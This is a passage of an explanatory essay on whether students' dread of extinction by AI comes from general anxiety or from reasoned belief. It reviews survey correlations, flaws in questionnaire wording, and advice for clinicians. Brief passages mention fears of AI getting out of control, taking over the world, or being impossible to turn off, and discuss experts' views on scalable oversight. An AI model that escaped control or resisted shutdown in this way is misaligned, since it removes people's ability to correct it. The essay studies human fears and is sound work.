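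Real students would be harder to sort out, because anxiety may also make people more likely to expect a catastrophe. Suppose that 150 of the 200 anxious students expect one, as do 350 of the other 800, and that distress still depends only on anxiety. About 41 of the 60 distressed students would then be among those who expect a catastrophe. Roughly 8% of the students who expect one would be distressed, compared with 4% of the rest, so the expectation would seem to double the risk of distress even though it had no effect.

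To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to compare students who are equally anxious. In this example, 24% of the highly anxious students are distressed, among believers and non-believers alike, compared with 1.5% of the other students in both groups. A bleak outlook could create the same false impression, so researchers would need to measure that too.

### Does fear of AI go with general anxiety?

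Anxious people tend to be more afraid of AI. In the largest study to test this, *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,270 German adults in January 2025. They used the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, as many of the student studies did, along with standard questionnaires about symptoms of anxiety and depression. The correlation between AI anxiety and general anxiety was 0.34, so general anxiety statistically accounted for about 12% of the variation in AI anxiety.

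*From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link among younger people. It analysed answers from 1,849 Arabic speakers in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, with an average age of 21. It measured fear of AI with four items, including fear of "robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". Participants were somewhat more afraid of AI if they scored higher on either side of intolerance of uncertainty: anxiety about what is coming, or a tendency to freeze when things are unclear. The participants passed the survey on through their own social networks in July 2023, and three quarters were women, so they may not represent young Arabs in general.

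For comparison, *Developing and evaluating a situated psychometric instrument for assessing climate anxiety* found a correlation of 0.26 between climate anxiety and general anxiety. Hajek and colleagues cite three earlier studies of other specific fears.

| Fear, with source | Measured beside | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI anxiety (Hajek and colleagues) | General anxiety | 0.34 |
| AI anxiety (Hajek and colleagues) | Depression | 0.32 |
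| Fear of robots and AI (Kerbage and colleagues) | Anxiety about an uncertain future | 0.24 |
| Fear of robots and AI (Kerbage and colleagues) | Freezing when things are unclear | 0.20 |
| Climate anxiety (*Developing and evaluating a situated psychometric instrument for assessing climate anxiety*) | General anxiety | 0.26 |
| Climate anxiety (cited by Hajek and colleagues) | General anxiety | 0.31 |
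| Fear of war (cited by Hajek and colleagues) | General anxiety | 0.64 |
| Anxiety about the coronavirus pandemic (cited by Hajek and colleagues) | General anxiety | 0.76 |

General anxiety seems to explain a modest part of what these AI scales measure. If anxiety about AI were just general anxiety, the figure for AI would probably be closer to the one for the pandemic. The comparison is rough, since the questionnaires differ and people answered them in different circumstances.

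Even that modest link may come partly from how people answer questionnaires. All 21 statements on the AI scale express a fear, so people who tend to agree with any statement score high. If they also tick more symptoms on the anxiety questionnaire, the two scores will rise together for reasons unrelated to AI.

Anxiety is also linked to worries about AI that don't depend on finding it frightening. PsyPost's *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression* describes a study in which people who worried about being left behind by AI also had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. People with this worry presumably expect AI to be worth having, so the link suggests that anxious people may worry about whichever aspect of AI they encounter.

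In *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students*, Jin, Wu and Jin (2026) tried to find out which comes first. In November 2025 they questioned 1,610 students about AI anxiety and symptoms of depression, then used software to work out which answers statistically depended on which others. In the resulting diagram, one arrow ran from fatigue to a fear of falling behind in AI, and another from poor concentration to a fear of humanoid machines. Both arrows run from depression to AI anxiety, as we would expect if the dread came from students' existing mental health.

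The directions of the arrows are uncertain. Jin and colleagues redrew the network 10,000 times from random resamples of the students. The arrow from fatigue pointed towards AI anxiety in about 55% of cases, barely better than chance, and the one from poor concentration did so in about 63%. They also questioned everyone only once, and acknowledge that such data can't show which symptom came first. Fatigue may well make students worry about keeping up with AI, but staying up late trying to keep up would also make them tired.

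### Which studies ask about extinction?

None of the scales behind the correlations in the table includes a question about extinction. The closest statements on the scale Hajek and colleagues used are about fear that an AI product will get out of control and malfunction, or that AI will lead to robots acting independently. A person can fear both without expecting anyone to die. The German respondents also barely distinguished these risks from worries about work. Their scores on the four statements about misuse and loss of control correlated at 0.86 with their scores on the statements about dependence on AI and lost jobs. A high total score may therefore show little more than general unease about AI.

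*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* also does not reliably separate dread about AI from general anxiety. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023, about three quarters of them aged 30 or under, and reported that 96% had a fear of death in connection with the rise of AI. But they had simply added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" to the start of each statement in a general questionnaire about existential anxiety, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". Anybody who skipped or misunderstood the added words would have answered about death in general.

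Other answers in the same survey are hard to believe. Nearly half the participants said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT, yet almost all of them reported fearing death because of it. When asked whether they knew that life has meaning, 82% said no. Alkhalifah and colleagues also excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis and didn't measure general anxiety separately, so their data can't show whether anxious people are more afraid of AI.

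In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 American adults about statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that most people disagreed with such statements. More neurotic and lonelier people tended to have less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. That fits the anxiety explanation, but people can view AI's impact unfavourably because of jobs or misinformation. The survey is also more than three years old, and it measured neuroticism as part of a ten-item test covering the whole personality.

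A few other scales sound relevant but measure something else. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. But introversion isn't anxiety, and warnings of extinction mostly concern future systems rather than ChatGPT. *Suspicious of AI?* borrowed items from an "Existential Threat Scale", but its examples refer only to "something bad" happening because of AI. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* separates nine dimensions of anxiety among 1,151 people, including a fear that machines will revolt. It mainly examines how these anxieties vary with gender, generation and experience of technology, so it can't show whether people who fear a revolt are anxious in general.

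The correlation between general anxiety and dread of extinction by AI could therefore be well above or well below 0.34. It might be higher because extinction is an uncertain threat that individuals can do little about, and anxious people tend to worry about such threats. It might be lower if many people first encounter the idea through an argument and accept it calmly.

### What does "doomed" mean?

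Vague wording makes it even harder to tell belief from mood. *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* quotes an interviewee who said "We are doomed", then explained that people are no match for AI and asked what would be left to do if it does everything better. Another interviewee wondered whether this was "the end for humanity" after talking about people losing their skills, motivation and creativity. In a survey, both might have counted as expecting human extinction, but what they described was closer to the fear of pointlessness.

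Hickman and colleagues' climate survey has the same weakness. It asked "Does climate change make you think that", followed by statements such as "humanity is doomed" and "the future is frightening". One of Ritchie's readers objected that every option was negative. A young person who thought the situation was serious but fixable had no statement to agree with, and may have settled for one that was too strong. Ritchie, who gets many emails from terrified young people, is sure that a lot of them really do mean "doomed", but she doubts that as many as half do.

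People may also use such answers to express how they feel. In 2015, researchers warned in the University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* that answers to their survey about humanity's future weren't necessarily considered assessments of particular risks. They thought the answers more likely reflected a general fear and a loss of faith in progress. The same may be true of some of the Colorado School of Mines students, whose estimates of P(doom) had two peaks.

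Vague survey wording can create a link between anxiety and belief where none exists. Suppose 100 calm students and 100 anxious ones all put the chance of extinction at 5%. If 20 of the calm students and 50 of the anxious ones would describe a 5% chance as "doomed", a survey would find that anxious students are two and a half times as likely to believe in doom, even though both groups made the same forecast. Vague surveys therefore make the anxiety and bleak-outlook explanations look better supported than they are.

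### Does the fear respond to evidence?

One indirect clue is whether people's fear rises with news about AI. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard talk, and that newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. People who were learning something should respond this way. Therapists also reported more fear about AI after Coxon resigned. But anxious people could have reacted more strongly to the same news, and a gloomy person could have taken it as confirmation. It would be stronger evidence that the dread follows from beliefs about AI if normally calm people had also become frightened, but nobody seems to have checked.

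Another clue is whether people can give reasons for their dread. Among the AI experts Field surveyed, opinions about the danger were correlated with knowledge of particular ideas, such as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. Only 15% of the experts familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar. This suggests that many experts' fears depend at least partly on how they expect AI to behave. The Harvard students who had taken a course on AI were more likely to call preventing extinction a global priority, perhaps for similar reasons.

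Being able to give reasons for the dread doesn't rule out general anxiety as its cause, though. Kerbage and colleagues note that people who are anxious about the future often gather information to reduce the uncertainty, and may then find that the information adds to their stress. The most anxious student in a class could therefore be the best informed. A calm student, meanwhile, may believe in the danger only because Hinton does. Deferring to an expert is reasonable for someone who can't judge the technical arguments, but it leaves her with little to say when a friend asks why she believes it. Asking what might change her mind would be better than asking for her reasons.

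Good counterarguments should help people whose distress depends on their estimate of the risk. If general anxiety is the cause, the relief should wear off quickly, as it seemed to for the content writer, who found some lower estimates and kept searching. But fear that remains after a good counterargument isn't always irrational. A student whose estimate falls from 50% to 5% still has reason to be afraid, just as she would have reason not to board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing.

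Behaviour is also evidence of what people believe. Alice Blair left MIT, which suggests that she meant what she said. Most voters who expected extinction in The Argument's poll didn't make AI a priority, but that doesn't show they were insincere, and neither does a student's carrying on as normal. It is more revealing when a student says the risk is one in a million and still can't sleep, because her estimate is unlikely to be what keeps her awake.

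### Anxious people can be right

If a perfect study found that everyone who dreads AI is highly anxious, it would explain why those people are frightened and others aren't, but it would not show whether AI is dangerous. Highly anxious people react to real dangers as well as imagined ones, so finding out whether their dread is warranted requires evidence about AI itself.

How often a person's fears have proved right matters to people who have no other evidence about the danger. If a student would have become convinced of a catastrophe whatever the evidence, her conviction gives her friends no extra reason to worry. Temperament can also lead people to underestimate a danger, so a cheerful student's confidence gives them no reason to relax if she has never looked into the subject.

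*Artificial intelligence anxiety* says clinicians should judge whether a patient's fear reflects realistic risks or has grown out of proportion to the actual threat. That is easy enough with a fear of lifts, but experts disagree so widely about the risk of extinction from AI that a therapist can't look up how much fear would be proportionate. A patient who puts the risk at 10% agrees with many AI researchers, and a therapist who treats that estimate as a symptom may lose the patient's trust.

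The review also recommends looking at consequences, such as lost sleep, falling grades, withdrawal from friends and thoughts of suicide. A clinician can assess these without taking a view on superintelligence, and students experiencing them need help whether their dread began with a podcast about AI or a lifelong habit of worrying. Often both may have contributed. The review describes AI anxiety as a reaction to stress that can amplify existing vulnerabilities, so two students could believe the same warning equally, and only the more anxious one might need treatment.
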